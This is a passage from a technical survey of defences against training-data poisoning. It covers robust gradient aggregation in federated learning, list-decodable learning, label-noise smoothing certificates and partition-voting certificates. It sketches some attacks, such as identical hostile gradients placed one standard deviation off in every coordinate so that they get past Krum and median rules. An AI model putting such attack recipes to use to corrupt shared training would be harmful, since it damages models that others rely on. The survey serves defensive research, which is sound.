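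Both methods require an estimate of ε. Prasad and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several values of ε, then choosing between the resulting models with pairwise tests on held-out data, which may itself contain outliers. In their regression experiments, this worked about as well as knowing the true value.

In those experiments, 10% of the examples were outliers. The error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1 as the number of inputs grew, while the errors of all the other methods tested rose. However, with d inputs, each outlier's inputs were about d times as large as a clean example's, so a simple check on length would have caught them. These results are therefore weaker evidence of robustness to a careful attacker than those from the Sever experiments, in which Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the outliers to evade such checks. Prasad and colleagues also reconstructed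 partly covered photographs of faces. Their method had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the next-best method and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction, but nobody had chosen the covered pixels to do harm.

### Simpler aggregation rules

Simpler aggregation rules are attractive because estimating a mean robustly at every step takes a lot of computation. Suppose a learner receives seven gradients. Five are honest: (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), with an average of (2, 2). An attacker controls the other two and sets both to either (16, 16), far from the honest gradients, or (3, 3), close to them. The errors in the table are distances from (2, 2).

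| Rule | How it combines the gradients | Attacker at (16, 16) | Attacker at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages them | (6, 6), error 5.66 | (2.29, 2.29), error 0.40 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value of each coordinate | (2, 2), error 0 | (2, 2), error 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two highest and two lowest values of each coordinate and averages the rest | (2.33, 2.33), error 0.47 | (2.33, 2.33), error 0.47 |
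| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to the gradients | (2.31, 2.31), error 0.44 | (2.31, 2.31), error 0.44 |
| Krum | Selects the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours | (2, 2), error 0 | (3, 3), error 1.41 |

Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f of the n gradients may be hostile, and selects the gradient with the lowest score. Here it counts three neighbours. Krum doesn't select the attacker's gradients when they are far away. When they are at (3, 3), each has an identical copy at distance 0 and two honest neighbours at distance 1, so it scores 2. The best honest gradient scores 3, so Krum selects one of the attacker's.

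The plain mean is by far the worst rule against the distant attack, but it beats every rule except the coordinate-wise median against the nearby one. The median's result is perfect because several of the honest values are 2. If the honest values in a coordinate were 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, two high outliers would move the median from 2 to 2.5.

Most of these errors are tolerable in two dimensions, but they become a problem in models with many parameters, because an error of e in each of d coordinates gives a combined error of e√d. The next table shows this for the earlier example with 10,000 parameters and 1% outliers, with normally distributed clean gradients and no sampling error.

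| Rule | How the error grows | Error with d = 10,000 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No limit; ε√d if outliers are no longer than clean gradients | 1.0 with that restriction |
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d | 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 1% at each end | ε√(d log(1/ε)) | 2.7 |
| Geometric median | ε√d | 1.0 |
| Krum | √d, even without an attack | 100 |
| Spectral filter | √ε | About 0.1 to 0.3 |

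The trimmed mean does worse than the median here even though it removes every outlier. If all the outliers are high, it also removes an equal number of clean low values, which leaves the average too high. Krum's error is large because it returns a single gradient instead of combining many, and any one clean gradient is about 100 away from the average.

Some versions of the median and the trimmed mean avoid this growth, but they are impractical. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) point out in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* that one multivariate trimmed mean achieves the best possible error but has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The Tukey median, which generalises the median to many dimensions, is NP-hard to compute.

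### Training with hostile participants

These rules matter most when many participants train a model together. Each computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. For example, a company might train a phone keyboard this way on users' typing without collecting their messages. Because the server never receives the data, it cannot check the examples, and a hostile participant can send any vector. Researchers call such participants Byzantine.

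Guarantees for robust rules in this setting usually depend on three assumptions. The first is an honest majority, since a hostile majority can place the median wherever it wants. (Krum's usual guarantee requires slightly more, n > 2f + 2, where f of the n participants are hostile.) The second is bounded variance, meaning that honest gradients computed on different samples do not differ too much. The third is that participants have similar data, so that an unusual gradient suggests an attack.

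An attacker can do a lot of damage without breaking any of these assumptions. For example, 10 of 50 participants might be hostile, and the model might have 10,000 parameters. As before, honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and are typically about 100 away from the true gradient. The hostile participants all send the same vector, which is one standard deviation above the true gradient in every coordinate. That vector is also 100 away from the true gradient, and none of its coordinates looks unusual.

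The attack shifts the mean by about 20, the geometric median by 26, the trimmed mean by 31 and the coordinate-wise median by 32. Krum picks the vector closest to its nearest neighbours, so it selects the hostile vector, of which there are ten identical copies, for an error of 100. Errors in honest gradients tend to cancel out over many steps, but the attacker can push in the same direction every time. Once the true gradient is shorter than the shift, the attacker can stop the model from improving or reverse its progress.

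A spectral filter would detect this attack, which adds about 1,600 to the variance along one direction. But the filter would be less sensitive than the earlier table suggests. With only 50 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, chance alone gives the honest gradients a variance above 200 along some direction, instead of 1, and a smaller attack could go undetected below that level.

Participants can limit this attack by averaging each gradient over more examples before sending it. Using 100 times as many examples reduces the standard deviation of the gradients by a factor of 10, and the shift that the attack can cause falls by the same factor. More examples do not help if the participants' data differ systematically, as they would if some of the keyboard's users wrote in another language.

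Robust rules can fail even when every participant is honest, if their data differ enough. Suppose that, for one parameter, seven of ten participants send a gradient of 0.3 and three send −0.9. The average is −0.06. The median, the geometric median and Krum all give 0.3, and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end gives 0.1. All four would move the parameter in the opposite direction to the average because they treat the minority as outliers.

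### When the plain mean is the better rule

Protection against arbitrary messages is unnecessary if participants run trusted software and the attacker can only corrupt their labels. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng and Li (2024) prove that the plain mean can then be more robust than leading robust rules, provided the participants' data differ enough from one another. Under that condition, they show that the mean's learning error is order-optimal, so no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The mean also performs better in their experiments.

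In logistic regression, the gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Flipping the label changes this difference by 1, which shifts the gradient by a distance equal to the input's length. If no input is longer than 1, flipping all of one participant's labels shifts that participant's average gradient by at most 1, and the mean over ten participants by at most 0.1. These limits do not depend on the number of parameters.

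In the example with gradients of 0.3 and −0.9, the median is wrong by 0.36 before anyone flips a label. The mean starts with no error, and one participant with flipped labels can add at most 0.1. This result depends on the participants having dissimilar data. If all ten had nearly identical data, the median would do better, because it would hardly move while the mean could still be off by 0.1.

The mean loses its advantage if a hostile participant can alter its software, because a single arbitrary message can then move the mean by any amount. It would also lose its advantage in least-squares regression with unbounded labels, where a single extreme label can ruin the model. The choice of aggregation rule therefore depends on whether the attacker controls the messages or only the labels, and on how much honest participants differ.

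### When most of the data are corrupt

None of these rules can be trusted once outliers are in the majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that a learner can still return a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is accurate, an approach called list-decodable learning. The learner needs a list because it may be unable to identify the genuine data. If only 30% of a set of product reviews are genuine, for example, the attacker could use the remaining 70% to create two more groups, each as large as the genuine one and just as plausible, and no algorithm could tell which of the three is real.

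If a fraction α of the data is genuine and the losses are strongly convex, Charikar and colleagues can list at most 2/α candidates, or at most six when α = 30%. For mean estimation, the best candidate is within O(σ√(log(2/α)/α)) of the true mean. A few hand-checked examples are then enough to choose from the list, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length. They call this the semi-verified model. When α is at least 51%, a single candidate suffices for mean estimation.

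Their algorithm starts by giving every training example its own copy of the model's parameters. It then repeats three steps:

1. Fit each copy to its own example, while keeping all the copies inside an ellipsoid and penalising the ellipsoid's size. A bad example can affect the parameters of a good one only by stretching the ellipsoid.
2. For each example, find the average of many copies that fits it best, where "many" means at least half the number of genuine examples. If this average fits much worse than the example's own copy, few other examples agree with it, and the algorithm reduces its weight.
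3. Stop when the ellipsoid is small enough. Otherwise, fit all the copies again with the new weights.

To get a list, the algorithm groups the copies into clusters, runs again on each cluster and returns one candidate for each.

The first step is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. It can be solved in polynomial time but is very large. With 100,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, the copies of the parameters alone contain a billion unknowns. Sever needs only one leading direction after each round of training. The guarantee is also loose when little of the data is corrupt, because the error bound for mean estimation stays around σ even as the corrupt fraction approaches zero, whereas Sever's kind of bound shrinks with √ε. For linear classification, Charikar and colleagues describe their general bound as essentially vacuous, since a model that ignores its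 inputs can satisfy it. The method is therefore most relevant to problems such as mean estimation or separating clusters when a large share of the data is suspect.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has simplified robust mean estimation, which matters for any method that uses it at every step. Many current algorithms give each data point a weight and try to minimise the greatest variance in any direction, while discarding at most a fixed fraction of the total weight. This problem is not convex, because the weighted average moves whenever the weights change, but earlier researchers had shown that algorithms do not get stuck at a bad solution if the discarded fraction is below one third. Above one third, the point where an algorithm stops can be arbitrarily far from the best solution.

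Oliveira and colleagues explain why simple methods succeed below the threshold. If the defender knew the true mean and measured the variance around it, the problem would be convex. The defender doesn't know the true mean, but they prove that the direction of improvement computed from the observed data is accurate enough to make progress on this convex problem. As a result, four reweighting methods work, each needing only one leading direction per step instead of a full covariance analysis. In their experiments, all four had the same threshold of one third.

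The optimisation error of the fastest of the four shrinks as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/T^¼ for the others. Making that error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many steps, rather than 10,000 times. But each step requires solving a quadratic optimisation problem, and the defender must know roughly how widely the clean data spread. These results are for estimating a single mean, and robust gradient descent would have to repeat the whole procedure at each training step.

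Taking fewer training steps would also help, because each step in the theory uses its own share of the data, so fewer steps leave more data for each estimate. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, analysed this idea, mainly for clean data with heavy tails rather than data from an attacker. Nesterov's method, which speeds up gradient descent by adding momentum, saved only a constant factor when the expected loss is strongly convex, because ordinary robust gradient descent already converges geometrically. The gains were larger for the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves towards a boundary point of the allowed region at each step. For linear regression with a fixed number of inputs and n examples, acceleration improved its error bound from about n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/5). But ordinary robust gradient descent already achieves about n^(−1/2)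 in a similar setting, so acceleration is not a reason to prefer Frank–Wolfe there.

A robustly trained model can still fail if the data distribution changes after training. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses this by minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution. But when the training data contain outliers, the reference is wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) model the two problems separately, as ε-contamination of the training set and a later shift in the test data. They measure the shift by Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

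The method first rewrites the worst-case problem as ordinary training with an added penalty on large parameters. It then alternates between updating the parameters and updating weights on the examples. The parameter updates use a robust estimate of the weighted average input, while the weight updates can safely use the raw, contaminated data. With roughly d/ε examples, the worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most O(σ√ε) times the product of the best parameter vector's length and the loss's maximum slope. The loss must be convex and grow no faster than linearly, which allows logistic regression and support vector machines but rules out least squares. Under squared loss, moving a tiny amount of probability far enough away makes the worst-case loss infinite even if the training data are clean.

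## Certifying predictions by smoothing over labels

Sever and robust gradient descent bound a model's average loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead built a classifier that attaches a pointwise certificate to every prediction, and they describe it as the first to do so against any kind of data poisoning.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a form of randomised smoothing, which predicts the majority outcome under random noise. If a wide majority of noisy versions agree, a small change to the original cannot reverse the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added the noise to the input that a trained model classifies, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues add it to the training labels.

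### Voting over noisy labels

If the training inputs and the learning algorithm are fixed, the prediction for a given test input depends only on the training labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore treat training and prediction as a single function that takes the labels and returns a class. The theory of smoothing applies to any function with two possible outputs, even one that includes a training run.

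For a problem with two classes, the smoothed prediction works as follows:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q, where q is less than ½.
2. Train on the noisy labels and predict the class of the test input.
3. Return the class that is more likely to come out of steps 1 and 2.

The probability of the winning class is its share of the vote, p. In the spam filter that takes the majority label of the five most similar messages, suppose all five are labelled "legitimate" and q = 0.1. The filter answers "legitimate" in 99.1% of noisy draws. If an attacker flips one of the five labels before the noise is added, the share falls to 95.3%. It falls to 77.5% with two flips and 22.5% with three, so the smoothed prediction survives two flips.

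This calculation is easy because only five labels matter. For a learner that uses thousands of labels in a complicated way, the defender needs a rule that turns the observed share p into a safe number of flips.

### Deriving the certificate

Let Y₁ be the observed labels and Y₂ any labelling that differs from them on r examples. Adding noise to Y₁ gives a probability distribution μ over labellings, and adding noise to Y₂ gives another distribution, ρ. If μ and ρ are similar enough, a class that wins by a wide margin under μ must also win under ρ.

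Rosenfeld and colleagues measure similarity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖μ), which is the average over draws from ρ of the logarithm of the ratio between a draw's probability under ρ and its probability under μ. Because the noise is independent for each label, the divergence is a sum with one term for each label. Labels on which Y₁ and Y₂ agree contribute nothing. Where they differ, one value has probability 1 − q under ρ and q under μ, and the other value has the reverse. Each such label contributes

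(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q),

and the total is r times this amount.

The next step is to find the smallest divergence at which the winning class could lose its majority. Its share is p under μ, and it loses its majority only if its share under ρ is at most ½. Discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart, so KL(ρ‖μ) must be at least as large as the divergence measured from the output class alone. That is the divergence of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Rosenfeld and colleagues take this general condition from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020).

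As long as r labels produce no more divergence than that, the prediction cannot change. Rearranging gives the certificate:

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

Both logarithms are negative, so the right-hand side is positive. The certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies the inequality.

With p = 0.99, the numerator is −3.23. At q = 0.1 the denominator is −3.52, so the ratio is 0.92 and no flips are certified. At q = 0.4 the denominator is −0.162, so the ratio is 19.9 and 19 flips are certified. More noise makes the two distributions harder to distinguish, so the same majority certifies more flips, but it also makes a 99% majority harder to get.

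| Noise level q | Radius with p = 0.99 | Largest minority share that certifies 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | About 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| 0.3 | 4 | About 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.4 | 19 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.45 | 80 | 0.5% |
| 0.475 | 322 | 10% |

Certifying a prediction against each additional flip requires the minority's share to be about 34 times smaller at q = 0.1, but only about 1.2 times smaller at q = 0.4.

### Why sampling is not enough

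Smoothing methods usually estimate p by sampling. Here, each sample would require training a model from scratch on a new set of noisy labels, which Rosenfeld calls "wildly intractable" for the thousands of samples that a meaningful bound needs.

Even thousands of samples would not certify much. If 10,000 trained models all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the minority's share is below about 0.07%, which certifies one flip at q = 0.1 and 36 flips at q = 0.4. Showing that the share is below 2 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million models that all agree, and no feasible amount of sampling could show that it is below 10⁻¹⁵³. For comparison, Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trained 10,000 models for each experiment on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

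A sampled certificate also has some chance of being wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing a learner for which they can bound p with a formula.

### Least squares removes the sampling

The learner converts each input into a list of k features, then uses least squares to fit a linear function of those features to labels of 0 and 1. It predicts class 1 if the function's value at the test input is at least ½. Least squares is an unusual choice for classification, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that with two classes it is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method.

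Its advantage is that the fitted value is a weighted sum of the training labels. If X is the matrix of training features, h the feature vector of the test input and λ the strength of a penalty on large parameters, the weights are

α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h,

and the prediction is class 1 when αᵀy ≥ ½. The labels y do not appear in the formula for α. A defender can therefore compute the weights once for each test input, and "retraining" on noisy labels means adding up the same weights with different labels.

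That alone would make sampling cheap, but it still could not establish a share of 10⁻¹⁵³. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a Chernoff bound, a standard way to show that a sum of many independent random terms is very unlikely to fall far from its average. Let y′ be the noisy labels. Whenever the score αᵀy′ is at most ½, the quantity exp(t(½ − αᵀy′)) is at least 1 for any t > 0. The probability of such a score is therefore no greater than the average of that quantity. Because the noise is independent, the average is a product with one factor for each training example:

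P(αᵀy′ ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × ∏ᵢ E[exp(−tαᵢy′ᵢ)].

The factor is q + (1 − q)e^(−tαᵢ) if the observed label is 1, and (1 − q) + qe^(−tαᵢ) if it is 0. The bound holds for every positive t, so the algorithm searches for the t that minimises it. This is a convex problem in one variable, which Newton's method solves quickly. Negative values of t bound the probability of a score of ½ or more in the same way, so the sign of the best t gives the predicted class.

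The certificate uses the bound on the losing class's probability in place of 1 − p. If this bound is ½ or more, the classifier still makes a prediction but certifies zero flips. No step involves random numbers, so the certificate holds with certainty. The extra computation for each test input grows linearly with the number of training labels.

Suppose that 1,000 training labels each have a weight of 0.001, and that 800 of them are 1 and 200 are 0. The score is 0.8, so the prediction is class 1. At q = 0.4, the noisy score averages 0.56, and by the Chernoff bound it has at most a 0.06% chance of falling to ½ or below. This certifies the prediction against up to 37 label flips. The true chance is about ten times smaller than the bound, and using it would raise the certified radius to about 50 flips.

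Both numbers are far below the 301 flips an attacker actually needs to bring the score below ½, given that each flip lowers it by at most 0.001. They are so low because the certificate uses only the vote share and must hold for every function with that share, including one that depends on just a few labels. A defender who knows the weights can calculate the effect of flips directly. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) does this exactly for individual test inputs.

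### A tighter bound, and more than two classes

Some of the radius is lost because the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces the difference between μ and ρ to a single number. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives guarantees for discrete data by comparing the two distributions outcome by outcome. Rosenfeld and colleagues show how to apply this approach to labels.

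In the earlier example with p = 0.99 and q = 0.1, the simple formula certifies nothing, but the tight radius is one flip. One flip makes any noisy labelling at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely as before, so the minority class's share can grow from 1% to at most 9%, and the prediction is safe. With two flips, the probability that the noisy labels match the attacker's version on both examples rises from 1% to 81%. In the worst case, the minority class wins on exactly these labellings, so its share could also rise from 1% to 81%, which would change the prediction.

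At q = 0.4, the same calculation certifies 33 flips instead of 19. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote share. The bound requires a computationally intensive calculation for each possible number of flips, but the results can be reused for every test input. Their published algorithm uses the simple formula, so switching to the tight bound could increase its radii without changing the classifier.

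With K classes, the noise replaces a label with probability q, choosing uniformly among the other K − 1 classes. The certificate becomes

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log(q/((1 − q)(K − 1)))).

The learner computes a score for each class using the same weights α, and the algorithm applies a Chernoff bound to every pair of classes. The weakest of these pairwise bounds determines how many label flips the prediction can withstand.

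The formula certifies fewer flips when there are more classes. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.4, it certifies 19 flips for two classes but only one for ten. With ten classes, the noise produces a particular wrong label only 4.4% of the time, compared with 40% for two, so an attacker's label is easier to distinguish from noise.

### Results on five datasets

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the classifier on five datasets, each with features that did not depend on the labels under attack:

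- **MNIST 1/7** contains only the handwritten ones and sevens. A small neural network trained on the other eight digits supplied 50 features.
- **Full MNIST** has all ten digits. The features were 30 components extracted from the images without using labels.
- **CIFAR-10** has ten classes of photographs. SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, supplied features that they then reduced to 128.
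- **Dogfish** supplied features from a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, after they had removed all the images labelled as dogs or fish.
- **IMDB** features were the average of pre-trained vectors for the words in each review.

The next table shows certified accuracy for one noise level on each dataset. The last column gives the accuracy that a constant classifier would certify at any number of flips.

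| Dataset | Training labels | q | Certified at 1 flip | Certified at 100 flips | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 52.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 62.3% | 10% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 51.7% | 50% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8% | 53.9% | 50% |

On MNIST 1/7, the defended classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.5%, against 99.1% for an undefended neural network. With 500 flips, or 3.8% of the labels, it still certifies 74.7% of the test images, while the same number of flips cuts the undefended network's accuracy to 46.7%, which is worse than guessing. The poor results on full MNIST are due at least partly to weak features, since the classifier certifies only 57% of the test images even with a single flip.

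The CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 flips, which is 0.35% of the training labels. Its certified accuracy stays above the 10% expected from guessing until 427 flips. (The paper's text gives q = 0.12 for this result, but its results table suggests q = 0.012.) Voting over models trained on separate partitions of the data has since produced larger certified radii.

The most striking comparison is on Dogfish, where 23 flips are enough to defeat the undefended network on over 99% of test images, but the smoothed classifier still has a certified accuracy of 81.3%. Certified accuracy drops below 50% at just over 100 flips, or more than 5% of the training set. The real gap in robustness may be larger, because the attack gives an upper bound on the undefended network's robustness and the certificate gives a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's.

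However, smoothing may not explain the difference. The undefended model was a neural network with a retrained top layer, while the defended one was a regularised least-squares classifier with different features. At q = 0.0001, the noise usually changes none of the 1,800 labels, so the smoothed classifier behaves almost exactly like plain least squares. The robustness on Dogfish therefore probably comes from the linear classifier, and smoothing provides a way to prove it.

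The IMDB results are weak. At q = 0.01, clean accuracy is 79.1%, but certified accuracy falls to 62.8% at one flip and is close to a constant classifier's by 100 flips. Every certified accuracy the paper lists for IMDB at this q is a multiple of 1/102, which suggests that these figures come from about a hundred reviews and could be off by up to ten percentage points.

To see how loose the certificates were, Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier, starting with the labels whose weights would move the score furthest in the wrong direction. On MNIST 1/7, accuracy under this attack was less than ten percentage points above certified accuracy. A gap of that size can still correspond to a large difference in the number of flips, since at q = 0.4 certified accuracy falls by only nine points between 500 and 1,000 flips.

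### How much noise to add

The best noise level varied widely between datasets. On MNIST 1/7, values near ½ gave the highest certified accuracy against large attacks, while on Dogfish the best value was 0.0001, the smallest tested. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest using less noise when the original classifier is more susceptible to label flips. If a few flips can change most predictions, a high noise level reduces the vote to near chance and leaves no majority to certify.

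Low noise looked useless in the earlier calculation with p = 0.99, but that calculation held the majority fixed. Less noise produces a larger majority, and the Chernoff bound can recognise shares far too small to measure by sampling. In the example with 1,000 equal weights, the certified radius rises as the noise falls:

| Noise level q | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37 flips |
| 0.1 | 65 flips |
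| 0.01 | 95 flips |
| 0.0001 | 121 flips |

As q approaches zero, the radius approaches 150, half the number of flips the prediction actually survives. In practice, numerical precision limits how small q can be. At q = 0.0001, the bound on the minority's share in this example is about 10⁻⁹⁷⁰, too small for a computer's standard number format. Rosenfeld and colleagues used high-precision software, but found that the computation required quickly became excessive as q fell below 0.0001.

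High noise has a different effect, which the results for MNIST 1/7 illustrate:

| Noise level q | Certified at 1 flip | Certified at 500 flips | Certified at 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 74.7% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 71.5% | 50.7% |
| 0.45 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 68.7% | 63.8% |

At q = 0.475, the classifier's certified accuracy falls by only nine percentage points at 2,000 flips, but it is below 73% even with no flips. This may be partly because the classifier makes little use of the labels. The algorithm predicts class 1 when the average noisy score is above ½. If s is the score with the observed labels and A is the sum of the weights, that average is (1 − 2q)s + qA, or 0.05s + 0.475A at this noise level. With A = 0.9, s would have to exceed 1.45 for the algorithm to predict class 1, far above the usual threshold of ½. The prediction then depends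 mostly on A, which does not depend on the labels. Such predictions are very stable for the same reason that a constant classifier's are, and at 2,000 flips the certified accuracy is only 14 points above the constant classifier's.

More recent experiments also suggest that label noise is useful mainly on easy tasks. Rose and Oprea combined it with noise on the inputs and with bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data. Against attackers who could change both inputs and labels, this improved on bagging alone only for the two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With strong noise, they could certify some predictions on MNIST ones and sevens against corruption of up to 3.5% of the training set. They point out that an image keeps most of its information when some noise is added to each pixel, but the label is an example's only supervision, so changing it is especially destructive.

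### Conditions for the certificate

The certificate remains valid even if the features are poor or the classes are not linearly separable, although poor features make the radii smaller. But the derivation requires that an attack change only the labels.

The method therefore requires that the attacker cannot change the training inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it also defends against clean-label attacks, arguing that changing an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label. The certificate does not support this, because the proof assumes that the weight of each training label is fixed, and changing one image's features changes the matrix X, which can change every weight.

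The features must also not depend on the untrusted labels. Otherwise, a flipped label could change the features of every example, which would again change the weights. The five experiments meet this condition, although the features for MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish rely on labels for other classes, which the defender has to trust.

The noise level q and the penalty strength λ must also be independent of the labels. Choosing q by comparing accuracies on labels the attacker may have changed breaks this condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues break it for λ, which leaves a gap in their published certificates. They set λ in proportion to an estimate of the label noise, calculated from how badly an unregularised fit misses the observed labels. An attacker who flips labels changes this estimate, and with it λ and all the weights. The proof covers flips only if λ stays at the value computed from the observed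 labels, not if the full algorithm is rerun on the altered ones.

The change in λ could be noticeable on a small dataset. If the squared errors of the unregularised fit on Dogfish add up to 100, flipping 23 labels that the model had fitted well would add about 1 each, raising λ by nearly a quarter. This would probably change few predictions, but the certificates do not rule out such changes. Recalculating λ for every set of noisy labels would not solve the problem, because the score would no longer be a weighted sum with fixed weights and the Chernoff bound would not apply.

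The defender can close the gap by choosing λ in advance or estimating it from trusted labels. Removing the penalty would also work, but without it the classifier certified its predictions against far fewer label flips on MNIST 1/7, although clean accuracy was almost 100%.

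## Training on separate partitions and voting

Label smoothing covers only changed labels, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had to use a linear model to avoid sampling. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi released in 2020, certifies predictions against attackers who insert or delete whole examples. It works without sampling for any deterministic learner, including a neural network.

The method limits how many models each training example can influence. It uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, to assign every example to one of k partitions. It trains one base classifier on each partition and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Ties go to the class with the lower index.

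### From votes to a certificate

The proof is short. Suppose an attacker makes r insertions or deletions. An example's partition depends only on the example itself, so each change alters only one partition. At least k − r classifiers therefore have the same training data and vote as before. In the worst case, the other r all switch from the leading class to the same rival, and each switch cuts the lead by two votes. The prediction does not change if the lead was at least 2r, or at least 2r + 1 if the rival would win a tie.

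If the leading class has N₁ votes and a rival has N₂, the rival cannot win as long as the attack size is at most

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all the rivals.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph. "Cat" gets 30 votes, "bird" gets 12, the other classes share 8, and "bird" wins ties. The formula gives (30 − 12 − 1)/2 = 8.5, which rounds down to a certified radius of 8 insertions or deletions. If eight votes switched from "cat" to "bird", "cat" would still lead by 22 to 20. A ninth switch would make it 21 to 21, and "bird" would win.

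The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi hash by adding up the pixel values, so an attacker could place a poisoned image in any partition by adjusting a few pixels. The proof covers this because it assumes that every change reaches a different classifier and flips its vote in the most harmful way. Putting a thousand poisoned images into one partition would still change only one vote.

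Other defences train each classifier on a random sample of the data, so one example can reach several classifiers. In principle, this makes little difference to the share of classifiers that flipped labels reach. Levine and Feizi consider 60,000 training examples, 50 labels for each classifier and 200 flipped labels. The flips would reach 15.4% of classifiers trained on random samples and at most 16.7% of those trained on separate partitions. But a defender using random samples has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of trained models, so the certificates are smaller and have some chance of being wrong.

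Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compare published results on CIFAR-10. Partition voting has a certified accuracy of over 46% at 10 insertions or deletions and about 34% at 20. The randomized methods have certified accuracies below 40% and 25% respectively, and their certificates have a 0.1% chance of error, but they cover a somewhat broader threat model.

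### What must be deterministic

The proof assumes that a partition the attacker hasn't touched always produces the same classifier. Ordinary training code breaks this assumption in several ways.

The partition an example is assigned to must not depend on the other examples. If the defender assigned examples to partitions in turn, inserting one at the start would move every later example to a different partition and could change every vote. The order of the data within a partition also matters, because neural network training gives different results for different orders. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each partition before training.

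They also fix each classifier's random seed using its partition's number. Using one seed for all the classifiers would be equally valid, but the classifiers would then tend to make the same mistakes. In the label-flipping experiments on MNIST with 3,000 partitions, separate seeds raised the vote's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the individual classifiers became slightly less accurate.

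The training code that Levine and Feizi adapted rescaled images using constants calculated from the whole training set, so a single inserted image could have affected every classifier. They calculated the constants separately for each partition instead.

### A version for label flips

If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can use all the inputs. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version does this in two ways.

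First, it forms the partitions without using the labels. It sorts all the inputs and assigns them to partitions in turn. An attack that only flips labels does not change this order, so a flipped example stays in its partition and one flip changes at most one vote. If the assignment depended on the label, a flip could move the example and affect two classifiers. Assigning the inputs in turn also makes the partitions equal in size. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, this raised the median certified robustness (the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%) from 606 flips with hashing to 645.

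Second, every classifier benefits from all the inputs, because the defender learns features once from all the unlabelled data, then trains each classifier on those features using only the labels in its own partition. For MNIST, Levine and Feizi used RotNet, a network that learns features by predicting how far an image has been rotated. For the other datasets, they used SimCLR, with a linear classifier for each partition.

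The certificate has the same formula as before, but r now counts label flips. It relies on trusted features, meaning input representations that the attacker cannot influence. If the attacker could alter even one image, the shared features might change, which could affect every vote.

### Results, and the comparison with label smoothing

The table shows the number of partitions that gave the highest median certified robustness in each setting. The traffic signs are from a German benchmark with 43 classes and 39,209 training images.

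| Dataset | Attacker changes | Partitions | Examples in each | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
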